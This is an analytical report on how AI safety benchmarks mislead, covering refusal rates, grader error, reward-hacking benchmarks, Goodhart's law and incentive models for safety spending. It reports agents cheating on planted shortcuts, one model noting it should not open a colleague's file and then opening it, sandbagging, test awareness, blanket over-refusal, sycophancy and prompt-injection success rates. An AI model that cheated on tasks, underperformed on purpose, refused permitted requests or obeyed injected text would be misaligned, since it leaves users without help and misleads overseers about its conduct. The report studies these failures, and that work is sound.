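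A high correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures capability. Suppose developers spend more each year both on computing power and on training models to refuse dangerous requests. Newer models will then be more capable and better safeguarded, so even a benchmark that measures the safeguards perfectly will correlate highly with capability. If jailbreak defences have improved in this way since 2024, the negative correlations in the table could now be positive on the same tests.

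In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model is both more capable and better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits the better alignment to changes in training, from how it chose the data to how it graded the model's answers. If that is right, a higher score for Astra than for Sol on a benchmark may reflect those changes, Astra's greater capability or both. Researchers could find out by training two copies of one model, with and without the changes, and comparing their scores. Ren and colleagues partly anticipate the problem, since they recommend recalculating the correlations whenever training methods change.

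Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation does not guarantee a good benchmark. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero.

People can also benefit from a safety gain that nobody worked for. For example, if larger models repeat fewer medical myths, their users are safer. But a high correlation between safety scores and general capabilities should make a funder doubt that safety research produced the gain. Ren and colleagues also call alignment theory, which reasons from the dangers of advanced AI to research problems, a "counterproductive paradigm". Their data show that some of the field's benchmarks are poor, but this doesn't support their conclusion about the theory, because a benchmark can be a poor test of a good idea.

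### Risks that benchmarks leave out

A safety benchmark whose scores don't depend on capability can still miss most of what makes a model dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and compared their methods with those of safety engineers, who usually judge a risk by how likely and how severe the harm would be.

Most of the benchmarks (170, or 81%) test for familiar problems using prompts written in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of a known type of problem, and only two look for kinds of failure that nobody had predicted. This is partly unavoidable, because a test needs a scoring rule and it is hard to write one for a failure nobody has predicted. A model can therefore pass every one of these benchmarks and still fail in a new way. Only 34% of the benchmarks state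 clearly which risks they cover.

Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for how they divide those levels. In 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass or failure rate, so a rude joke and working instructions for a poison can each count as one failure.

Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction for how often users make each kind of request:

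exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They illustrate it with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, and request rates from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below applies their formula to their figures.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Requests answered per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
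| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,010 |

The paper reports about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but its own formula gives different figures. With the corrected figures, the model refuses a slightly higher share of sexual requests than violent ones, but it answers almost six times as many sexual requests because users send so many more of them.

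The results are still not probabilities of harm. The formula works only if real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's, and it counts every answer as equally bad, even though eleven harmful answers about self-harm could easily do more damage than 9,000 pieces of erotica.

### Why refusal rates mislead

A model can get a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything. Suppose testers send two models 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones. The first model refuses all 200. The second refuses 95 of the dangerous requests and 4 of the harmless ones. A benchmark that uses only the dangerous requests scores the first model higher, 100% to 95%, even though that model is useless.

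Anthropic raised this problem in a post on safety evaluations on 13 November 2026 (Business Standard, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic acknowledged that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

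Anthropic's main example is a user who talks about suicide. A model that refuses every question about suicide does well on a refusal test, but it gives the user no support and doesn't direct them to human help. Ryan reports that the company counts a bare refusal to someone in crisis as a failure in itself. Training a model to raise its refusal score could therefore leave more people without help.

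Testers can reduce the problem by also reporting unnecessary refusals. Scale AI's *Fortress* (2025) has more than 1,010 prompts on subjects such as chemical weapons, terrorism and fraud, and pairs each with a similar but harmless one. It scores models separately on how readily they produce harmful content and how often they refuse the harmless prompts. The model that refused all 200 requests would get the best possible score on the first measure and the worst on the second.

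A good answer to someone in crisis neither refuses nor simply does as asked, so even two rates can't describe it. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for a $5 million grant programme, Anthropic asks researchers to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail and to treat both harm and excessive refusal as failures. For self-harm, clinicians would probably have to write or check the marking scheme, which costs more than counting refusals.

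Refusal rates are still useful because they are easy to measure and work fairly well for requests that have no legitimate purpose. Such requests may be rarer than people expect, since a vaccine researcher and a terrorist can ask similar questions about a virus. Anthropic recommends that models answer legitimate requests in such fields but withhold operational details that would help someone cause harm. The company has a commercial interest in this view, because refusals annoy paying customers, but that doesn't affect the suicide example.

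### Long conversations

Most users send a model more than one message, and so do people trying to misuse it. Anthropic warns that people seeking harmful information extract it by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Even without escalation, a single-prompt score understates the risk of a bad answer over a whole conversation. If a model has a 1% chance of a bad answer to each message, independently of what came before, it has an 18% chance of giving at least one in a conversation of 20 messages. A skilled attacker who learns from each refusal would succeed more often.

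The same arithmetic applies to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tested models with up to 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, the rates per attack would be about 17% and 0.16%. The same model could therefore score 17% in one report and 94% in another, depending on how many attacks were counted.

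### Errors by automated graders

Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of transcripts. Small errors by the grader can matter a great deal when real failures are rare. If a model fails at a true rate *p*, and the grader catches a share *s* of the failures but wrongly flags a share *f* of the good answers, the reported failure rate is

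*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. A model that fails 1% of the time then gets a reported failure rate of 2.9%. If its successor fails half as often, the reported rate falls only to 2.4%, a drop of about 15%.

Anthropic recommends checking automated graders against human experts and publishing the statistical uncertainty. The check needs to include enough real failures, because a grader that approved every answer in this example would agree with the experts 99% of the time but miss every failure.

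### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR (2026) raised this concern in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, where it thought that test awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

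A model could deliberately do worse on tests of dangerous abilities, which would make it look safer than it is. Researchers call this sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report gives two possible motives. A model might be reluctant to act dishonestly in the test, or it might want to seem harmless so that the company will deploy it or monitor it less.

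More realistic tests should help, but they can be dangerous. After models attacked real systems during evaluations, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access. That was sensible, but a model without internet access has another clue that it is being tested, and testers learn less about how it behaves online.

### CheatBench and the Frontier Hazard Tracker

If two benchmarks measure the same property, they should give similar results for the same models. Psychologists call this convergent validity. Two 2026 projects that measure reward hacking offer a small test of it.

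*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents a difficult task and plants a clue to a forbidden shortcut. In one task, the agent has to work out a photograph's location from what the picture shows. The image file contains a pointer to a second file with the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is allowed, but trying to open the second file counts as cheating. The benchmark has ten equally weighted categories, including mathematics, creative writing, board games and software.

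The rules are mostly implicit. In a protein-design task, the agent takes a test so that a manager can assess its abilities, and it comes across the location of a colleague's submitted designs. After seven failed attempts, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at the colleague's work, then opened the file in its next action. This makes it hard to argue that Opus 5 misunderstood the rules, though some readers may think that looking at a colleague's file is normal in an office.

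Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks, one of which tests for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. Three models appear in both sets of results in the same version, and two others appear in both but in different versions.

| Model | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker | Same version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% | Yes |
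| Claude Fable | 46% (version 5.1) | 4.1% (version 5.2) | No |
| OpenAI's Astra | 47% (GPT-6) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2) | No |

Both benchmarks show Opus 5.5 cheating much less than the other two models they share, but they rank Gemini and Grok in opposite orders. With only three models, two random rankings would agree at least this well half the time. Opus 5.5's lead of more than 45 points on each benchmark is better evidence that the benchmarks agree.

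The two benchmarks give different rates for the same model. Opus 5.5's rate is almost three times as high on CheatBench as on the tracker, Grok's is about one and a half times as high, and Gemini's is about 1.2 times as high, so no single conversion factor would turn one score into the other. The drops for Fable and Astra are much larger, but the new versions may cheat less, so we can't use those rows to measure how far the benchmarks differ.

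### Why the two benchmarks differ

The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference. Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of CheatBench's mathematics episodes and never in five of the other categories. Without mathematics, its average cheating rate would fall from 11% to less than 6%, close to its result on the tracker.

Scores also depend on how a benchmark defines cheating. CheatBench counts an agent as cheating if it opens a forbidden file, even if it then ignores the contents and does the work honestly. A third benchmark, *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), measures the result instead. It plants a shortcut in a machine-learning task. The shortcut works on the data the agent can see but not on a hidden set, so an agent that does much better on the visible data than on the hidden set has probably used it. An agent could cheat by CheatBench's definition and still pass a test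 of this kind.

The scaffold a model runs in can reverse its ranking. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6% of the time in Meta's own coding software, the lowest rate of the six models tested in both settings, and 96.6% in a general-purpose scaffold, the highest. These averages leave out CheatBench's sycophancy category. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated less than Grok 4.6 in the developers' own software but more in the general-purpose scaffold. A similar effect could explain why the tracker ranks Gemini and Grok 4.7 in the opposite order, so the disagreement need not mean that either benchmark is wrong.

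A task's wording can matter just as much. One chess task originally asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which might seem to invite them to use one. When Phan and colleagues changed a sentence so that the agent had to show its ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. Adding "Don't cheat!" or an instruction to submit one's own work often reduced cheating too, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of the paper, told IT Brew that such instructions can work well for businesses but can have unintended effects if the wording isn't precise.

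Agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less than the others. This is some evidence that awareness of a test doesn't always make a model look better. But the most tempting tasks might make a model both more suspicious and more likely to cheat, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of awareness.

CheatBench's results also change over time. In September, Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 48.2%. In the current table, Astra is at 47% and Fable 5.1 is at 46%, while the newer Opus 5.5 has a much lower rate than either. A difference of a point or two between models means little if a routine update can reverse it.

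### How weaker models can look safer

An agent can only take CheatBench's bait if it finds it. Its chance of cheating this way is

P(cheats) = P(finds the clue) × P(cheats, given that it has found the clue)

An agent that finds 20% of the clues and acts on 90% of those it finds would have a cheating rate of 18%, the same as an agent that finds 90% and acts on 20% of those, though the second agent is more trustworthy. If the first agent got better at searching and found 90% of the clues, but still acted on 90% of those, its cheating rate would rise to 81%.

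Phan and colleagues found signs of this in two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cheated less than several newer ones on matched tasks. The older models found fewer clues but also acted on a smaller share of those they found, so weaker searching explains only part of the difference. GPT-5 still cheated in 95% of the photograph tasks, compared with 5% of the protein-design tasks.

Other research links cheating with capability. The US standards agency NIST describes an experiment in which researchers made tests that models could pass only by cheating, and more capable models generally cheated more. This fits the negative correlations that Ren and colleagues found for sycophancy and behaviour in text games. But the link doesn't always hold. Excluding sycophancy, Opus 5 cheated 48.8% of the time on CheatBench, while its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated only about 11% of the time. The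 score alone doesn't show whether Anthropic trained the newer model to behave more honestly or the newer model is better at avoiding this kind of trap.

### What a safety score can support

CheatBench provides good evidence for the narrow claim that Opus 5.5 cheats less than Grok 4.7 on its tasks when each model runs in its developer's own software. Opus has the lower cheating rate in all ten categories, and the overall gap is 67 points. A company choosing between the two for similar work has good reason to consider this result. If it needs an agent for cybersecurity, it should look for tests in that field. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity, all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

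The researchers put a temptation to cheat in nearly every CheatBench test, so Opus 5.5's 11% is not the chance that it will cheat on an ordinary task. If it also gives in to 11% of such temptations at work, it will cheat about 110 times in a million tasks when one task in 1,000 contains a temptation, and about 11,000 times when one in ten does. CheatBench doesn't measure how often temptations occur at work, or how much damage results when an agent gives in.

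Even a score of zero leaves a lot of doubt about how often a model cheats. Opus 5.5 never cheated in the creative-writing category, but that category had about 20 episodes, and a model that cheats 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of not cheating in any of them. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

Developers can better estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use by testing them on tasks people have actually given them, rather than on scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the result depends on how accurately OpenAI's monitoring flags misbehaviour, and it applies to coding at OpenAI, where the work and users may be very different from those at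 a hospital or bank.

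## Why would a misleading metric draw resources away from safety?

A metric can mislead people even if nobody tries to exploit it. Suppose a test measures how safe each of a group of models is, with some random error. If *t* is a model's true safety and *e* is the error, both measured from the group's average, the model's score is

*x* = *t* + *e*

If *t* and *e* are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the best estimate of the model's true safety is

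E[*t* | *x*] = *x* × Var(*t*) / (Var(*t*) + Var(*e*)) = *x*/2

Suppose true safety and the metric's error each have a standard deviation of 5 points. A model that scores 10 points above average is then expected to be only 5 points safer than average, with the other 5 points due to luck, and there is about an 8% chance that it is less safe than average. A customer who picks the top scorer is still making the best choice available. But a developer or funder who takes the 10 points at face value may conclude that a safety problem is nearly solved and move money elsewhere.

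Rare but very large errors are worse. Suppose 1% of the models saw the test's answers in training, which adds 30 points to their scores. A model that scores 10 points above average almost certainly didn't see them, so its expected true lead is still about 5 points. But a model that scores 30 points above average has a 99% chance of having seen them. Its expected true lead is only 0.2 points, so a customer would do better to buy the model with the lower score.

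In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of pushing a measure too far depends on how often extreme errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when doing so does nothing for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. Harm is more likely when the errors have a long tail, meaning that very large ones are not especially rare.

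*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that what developers train a model to do always differs somewhat from what they want, and that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Both premises are plausible, but developers could instead watch for the start of harm using a second measure that nobody is optimising. That works only if people can notice the harm and undo it, and the paper is mainly concerned with an irreversible loss of control.

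### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in which random error is one of four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal.

Regressional Goodhart is the ordinary case in which a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and choosing an AI model by a noisy safety score is similar. This form is the easiest to correct, because anyone who knows the size of the error can discount the score, as in the halving above.

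In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Among models that refuse between 60% and 90% of dangerous requests, a higher refusal rate may well indicate better judgment. But a developer that pushes the rate to 100% may get a model that refuses everything. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolating beyond the data, and warns that it is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the proxy stops tracking the goal suddenly.

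In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of a chatbot's answers as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so length is a sign of quality. But a model trained to write longer answers may add words without adding information.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone games the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not cover it, because the models of 2022 weren't capable enough to game a proxy, but predicted that later models might be. Some now are, as agents showed when they opened forbidden files on CheatBench. A developer can also game a proxy, for example by tuning a special version of its model to win votes on Arena.

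The same symptom can have several causes. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) calls the four forms "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", and asks for evidence of the mechanism in each case. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up ratings and the model began flattering users, the cause could have been extremal, if ratings track quality until answers become very agreeable. It could also have been causal, if good answers tend to be pleasant but making an answer more pleasant never makes it better. Giving the ratings less weight might have solved the problem in the extremal case, but in the causal case any weight would have rewarded pleasantness for its own sake.

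### How rewarding capability can reduce safety work

These four forms explain how a metric goes wrong, but not why a developer would then spend less on safety. Economists have a standard explanation, which Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) introduce in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a dispute over teachers' pay. Supporters of tying pay to pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. One teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils answers to the state's tests to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right, and that a fixed wage may be better than any bonus when an employer can measure only part of a job.

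The same reasoning applies to a developer that divides its effort between capability (*c*) and safety (*s*). Suppose its total cost is

(*c*² + *s*²)/2 + *gcs*

where *g* is how much each kind of work gets in the way of the other, for example because both need the same computers or the same engineers. Customers and investors reward the developer according to a metric. Each unit of capability work raises the metric by one point, each unit of safety work raises it by *m* points, and each point is worth *w*. The developer also cares about safety for its own sake, which is worth *b* per unit of safety work. Its net benefit is then

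*w*(*c* + *ms*) + *bs* − (*c*² + *s*²)/2 − *gcs*

The developer does more of each kind of work until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. Setting the derivatives with respect to *c* and *s* to zero gives

*w* = *c* + *gs*

*wm* + *b* = *s* + *gc*

The first equation means that *c* = *w* − *gs*. Putting this into the second gives *s*(1 − *g*²) = *b* + *w*(*m* − *g*), so

*s* = (*b* + *w*(*m* − *g*)) / (1 − *g*²)

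*c* = (*w*(1 − *gm*) − *gb*) / (1 − *g*²)

These formulas apply when *g* is between −1 and 1 and neither effort comes out negative. If the formula for *c* gives a negative number, the developer does no capability work and *s* is *b* + *wm*. The table shows the results when *g* and *b* are both 0.5.

| Value of a point on the metric (*w*) | Safety effort if *m* = 0.2 | Capability effort if *m* = 0.2 | Safety effort if *m* = 0.8 | Capability effort if *m* = 0.8 |
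|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.47 |

When safety work has little effect on the metric (*m* = 0.2), raising *w* from 0 to 1 cuts safety effort from 0.50 to about 0.27 and raises capability effort from 0 to about 0.87. The developer cares about safety as much as before, but its capability work has made safety work harder. Safety effort rises slightly while the reward is weak and falls below its starting level only once *w* passes about 0.42. When safety work has a large effect on the metric (*m* = 0.8), the same increase in *w* more than doubles safety effort, to about 1.07, and capability effort reaches only about 0.47.

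Once the developer is doing both kinds of work, a stronger reward reduces safety effort if *m* is less than *g* and increases it if *m* is greater than *g*. So even a metric that rewards safety work can do harm if that reward is too small to make up for the competition between the two kinds of work.

A funder trying to pay for safety can reduce safety effort by rewarding a safety benchmark that mostly measures capability. In the starting case, *w* is 0.5, *m* is 0.2 and safety effort is 0.47. The funder then offers 0.5 per point on a benchmark that rises by 0.8 points per unit of capability work and 0.2 points per unit of safety work. The developer's benefit from a unit of capability work rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while its benefit from a unit of safety work rises only from 0.6 to 0.7. As a result, safety effort falls to 0.33.

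### When the result fails

The model's prediction depends on safety and capability work competing. If each makes the other easier, *g* is negative. With *g* at −0.2 and *m* still at 0.2, raising *w* from 0 to 1 increases safety effort from 0.52 to 0.94. If safety work also makes an AI model more capable, it raises the capability metric too, so *m* is higher than it looks. Training an AI model to follow instructions accurately may have this effect, since customers want it and it makes the AI model easier to control.

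The developer's own concern for safety may also grow with its success. A company with more customers has more to lose from a scandal, and its staff may worry more about a stronger model. If *b* rises by more than 0.3 for each unit of *w*, safety effort increases even when *m* is only 0.2.

Success also brings in money. Suppose higher sales let the developer halve all the costs in the model. Both kinds of effort would double. With *w* at 1 and *m* at 0.2, safety effort would be 0.53, slightly more than with no reward, but safety would still make up less than a quarter of total effort. A fall in safety's share of the budget is therefore weak evidence that safety work has shrunk.

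It might seem simplest to offer a larger reward for safety itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why this can be expensive. If the measure of safety is noisy, the reward is partly a lottery, and people who dislike risk want to be paid for taking part. In their model, that extra cost is

½*rv*²*σ*²

where *r* is how much the person dislikes risk, *v* is the reward per point and *σ*² is the variance of the measurement error. Doubling the reward quadruples the cost. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for any other task that competes with it.

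An employer can also restrict the competing work. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue, for example, that employers should limit personal business during office hours more tightly for a bureaucrat on a fixed wage than for a salesperson on commission, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to focus on the job. A rule that no model goes on sale until its safety tests are finished would be a similar restriction. Alternatively, the employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. An AI company could do this with a safety team whose pay doesn't depend on launch scores, although the team would still compete with everyone else for computing power.

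Weakening the reward for capability is harder. A school board can stop paying for test scores, but an AI developer's rewards come from many customers and investors. A single customer who ignored the metric would hardly change the developer's incentives.

### Races between developers

Competition can make a developer's reward depend on small differences. If all customers buy the model with the highest score, a one-point lead is worth far more to a developer with rivals than to a monopolist. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case, where the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything.

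Each team in their model has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, so *e* measures the enmity between teams.

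Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore holds back only if

*s* ≤ *d*/*e*

The leader chooses the highest safety level it can without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), that level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* is 0.4, the chance is 50%. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

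Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can also increase the danger. They found that information about the teams' capabilities can increase it too, because a leader that knows its lead is small knows how much safety it has to give up. A public capability leaderboard supplies such information, so it could make a race more dangerous even if its scores were perfectly accurate.

A better metric might let the leading team be safer, as a change to their model shows. Suppose the prize goes to the team with the best published score, and the score adds back a fraction *m* of what each team loses by being safe. The leader's highest safety level is then *d*/(*e*(1 − *m*)). With complete enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead (*d*) of 0.2, raising *m* from 0 to 0.5 doubles that level from 0.2 to 0.4.

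The winner-takes-all assumption exaggerates the pressure on most developers today. Several companies sell competing models, and a customer who leaves one month may return the next. The assumption fits better if a developer believes that whoever first automates AI research will gain a permanent lead.

### When buyers can't see safety

Competition would encourage safety if customers could recognise a safe model and were willing to pay for it. Suppose a safe model costs a developer $8 more per customer than an unsafe one, and spares each customer an average of $20 in harm. The developer and customer would together be $12 better off with the safe model. But customers who can't tell the models apart will pay the same for both, so a developer that skips the safety work keeps the $8. If every developer does this, customers learn to expect unsafe models and won't pay extra for any of them. The economist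 George Akerlof described this problem in the market for used cars in 1970.

A safety test can help only if unsafe models tend to fail it. Customers will pay at most $20 extra for a model that passes. If safe models pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 70%, safety work raises the chance of passing by 20 percentage points. That is worth at most $4 to the developer, less than the $8 the work costs. If unsafe models pass only 30% of the time, safety work is worth up to $12, and it pays for itself as long as customers trust the test enough.

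Gaming the test can remove a developer's financial incentive to make its model safe. Suppose the developer can spend $1 on coaching an unsafe model until it passes 85% of the time, which brings in up to $11. Making the model safe would bring in at most another $1 and cost another $7, so a developer that cares only about profit will choose the coaching.

Even a perfect test wouldn't help if the $20 of harm fell on people who never bought the model. The developer would then need some other reason to act, such as legal liability, regulation or its own conscience.

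Reputation gives companies a reason to prevent harm that would become public, but buyers who can't judge each company may judge the whole industry. Dave and colleagues cite an estimate that the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal cut other German carmakers' annual sales in the United States by 23.5%, even after counting the customers who switched to them from Volkswagen. A company that expects its rivals to share the damage has less reason to prevent a failure, though the shared risk also gives those rivals more reason to press for common standards.

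### A simulated market

The simulation by Dave and colleagues combines many of these pressures. Six fictional developers compete over 40 simulated months. The simulation also includes an evaluator, a news outlet, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, fixed rules determine all the decisions. In others, a language model (usually Claude Sonnet 4.6) plays the developers, funders and regulator.

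In the simulation, each developer divides its monthly budget between research and development (R&D), safety and product. R&D makes its model more capable. In directing R&D, the developer gives 80% weight to what it believes the benchmarks reward and 20% to what its customers seem to want. Safety spending makes the model safer and harmful incidents less likely. Product spending helps the developer understand its customers and makes them slower to leave. Because the three shares add up to 100%, the simulation assumes that safety competes with capability for money, so its results can't be evidence that the two compete in practice.

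The researchers also made the benchmarks measure a different mix of qualities from the one customers need. By the end of a run, safety makes up about 22% of what customers need but only about 15% of what the 13 benchmarks measure. Reasoning makes up about 26% of what the benchmarks measure, compared with 18% of what customers need at the start of a run.

No benchmark score appears in the formulas that the funders use in the rule-based runs. Venture capitalists favour developers with a small but growing market share, good press and few incidents. Corporate investors also like good press and few incidents, but prefer developers that already have a large share. Governments and foundations use the same formula:

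(1 − incident rate) × growth in market share

A developer that gains 10 points of market share with an incident rate of 20% scores 0.08, while one that gains 5 points with no incidents scores 0.05, so even a foundation prefers the developer with more incidents. Benchmarks affect funding indirectly, because some customers choose models by their benchmark scores and the press reports large gains. When a language model plays the funder, it also receives the leaderboard.

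Dave and colleagues measure how misleading a benchmark is by its score–satisfaction gap. This is a model's published score minus its customers' average satisfaction, weighted toward those whose needs best match the benchmark. Suppose a model rates 0.7 for reasoning and 0.5 for communication. A benchmark that is 80% reasoning and 20% communication gives it a score of 0.66. Customers whose needs are 40% reasoning and 60% communication have a satisfaction of 0.58, so the gap is 0.08.

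The main experiment replaced public benchmarks with private holdouts, whose questions the evaluator keeps secret. In the runs with a language model, the gap shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened on the other three, which test instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The clinical benchmark mostly tested knowledge. Its private version gave more credit for general reasoning, at which the developers were stronger, so scores rose although customers were no better served. When the private questions tested the same mix of skills as the public ones, the pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs. In the simulation, then, the effect came from what the private questions tested rather than from keeping them secret.

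More accurate scores did little to change what developers built. In the rule-based runs, at least 93% of the change in the gaps came from scoring the same abilities differently. But the rules left developers little room to respond because they fixed how closely R&D follows the benchmarks, and no rule cut safety spending when a benchmark score fell. These runs therefore can't show whether a misleading benchmark draws money away from safety.

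Dave and colleagues stress that even their holdout results are hypotheses. They chose the benchmarks' weights, and every score and gap depends on those weights. The three-month delay before private scores appear is the only assumption behind the holdout result that they fitted to real data. If only the customers who care most about safety are counted, four of the 13 benchmarks switch from shrinking the gap to widening it, or the reverse. The simulation also leaves out developers' internal safety tests, which can delay real releases.

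In a smaller experiment on conflicts of interest, the evaluator sold developers early information about new tests and extra attempts at each benchmark, where only the best attempt counted. In two runs with a language model, the gap between scores and satisfaction widened slightly, and the average share of spending that developers put into safety fell by about 1.1 percentage points. The developer modelled on Anthropic cut its safety share by 2.2 points while gaining about 8 points of market share.

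Two runs are too few to rule out chance, and the choice of language model made a much bigger difference than the conflict of interest did. In the holdout experiment, developers spent 26% to 30% of their budgets on safety when Claude Sonnet 4.6 played them, and 20% to 24% when Claude Opus 4.6 did. The conflict-of-interest result is still worth testing outside the simulation by checking whether developers that pay for extra attempts or early access later spend less on safety.

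## Have these metrics changed decisions about safety spending?

Developers have delayed models and added safeguards after bad test results and real incidents, and in several cases they cited these as the reason. There is much less evidence that a misleading figure led anyone to spend less on safety.

The table grades the link between the figure and the decision in the main cases. A link is documented if the decision-maker stated it or a written policy specifies it. It is plausible if the decision-maker had the figure and a reason to act on it, but other causes could explain the decision equally well. Weaker links are speculative.

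| Decision | What the decision-makers knew | Change for safety | Did a figure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter testing periods, 2025 | Rivals' new models | Days of testing instead of months | Speculative |
| Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Results of tests on biological weapons | More protection | Documented |
| OpenAI's "code red", December 2025 | Google's benchmark scores and user numbers | None reported | Plausible for the decision, speculative for safety |
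| Anthropic's new pause policy, February 2026 | The strength of its rivals | A weaker promise to pause | Speculative |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Attacks and escapes by its own agents | Delayed training | No, incidents did |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests and researchers' concerns | A release called off | Documented, together with the concerns |
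| Anthropic's six-week delay, November 2026 | Signs that AI is speeding up AI research | Delayed training, reassigned staff | Plausible |

### Investors

Economists usually measure investors' reactions with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then work out how far it departed from that pattern on the day of some news:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βR*ₘ)

where *R* is the share's return that day, *R*ₘ is the market's, and *α* and *β* come from months of earlier trading. A study of model launches would compare abnormal returns after strong and weak scores. That has hardly been possible for the companies that matter most. Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November 2026, and OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Google and Meta have long trading records, but they also have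 large advertising businesses, which blur the effect of any one model.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 after it announced a training delay on 30 November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At the share count implied by the offer price, that added about $260 billion to the company's value. A single day's rise is too little evidence to conclude that investors reward caution.

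But it was only the seventh day of trading, far too early to estimate *α* and *β*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the index company MSCI was also adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. And part of the news was old, because Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus a delay of more than a month. The rise is fair evidence that investors didn't see the delay as a disaster, but it shows little else.

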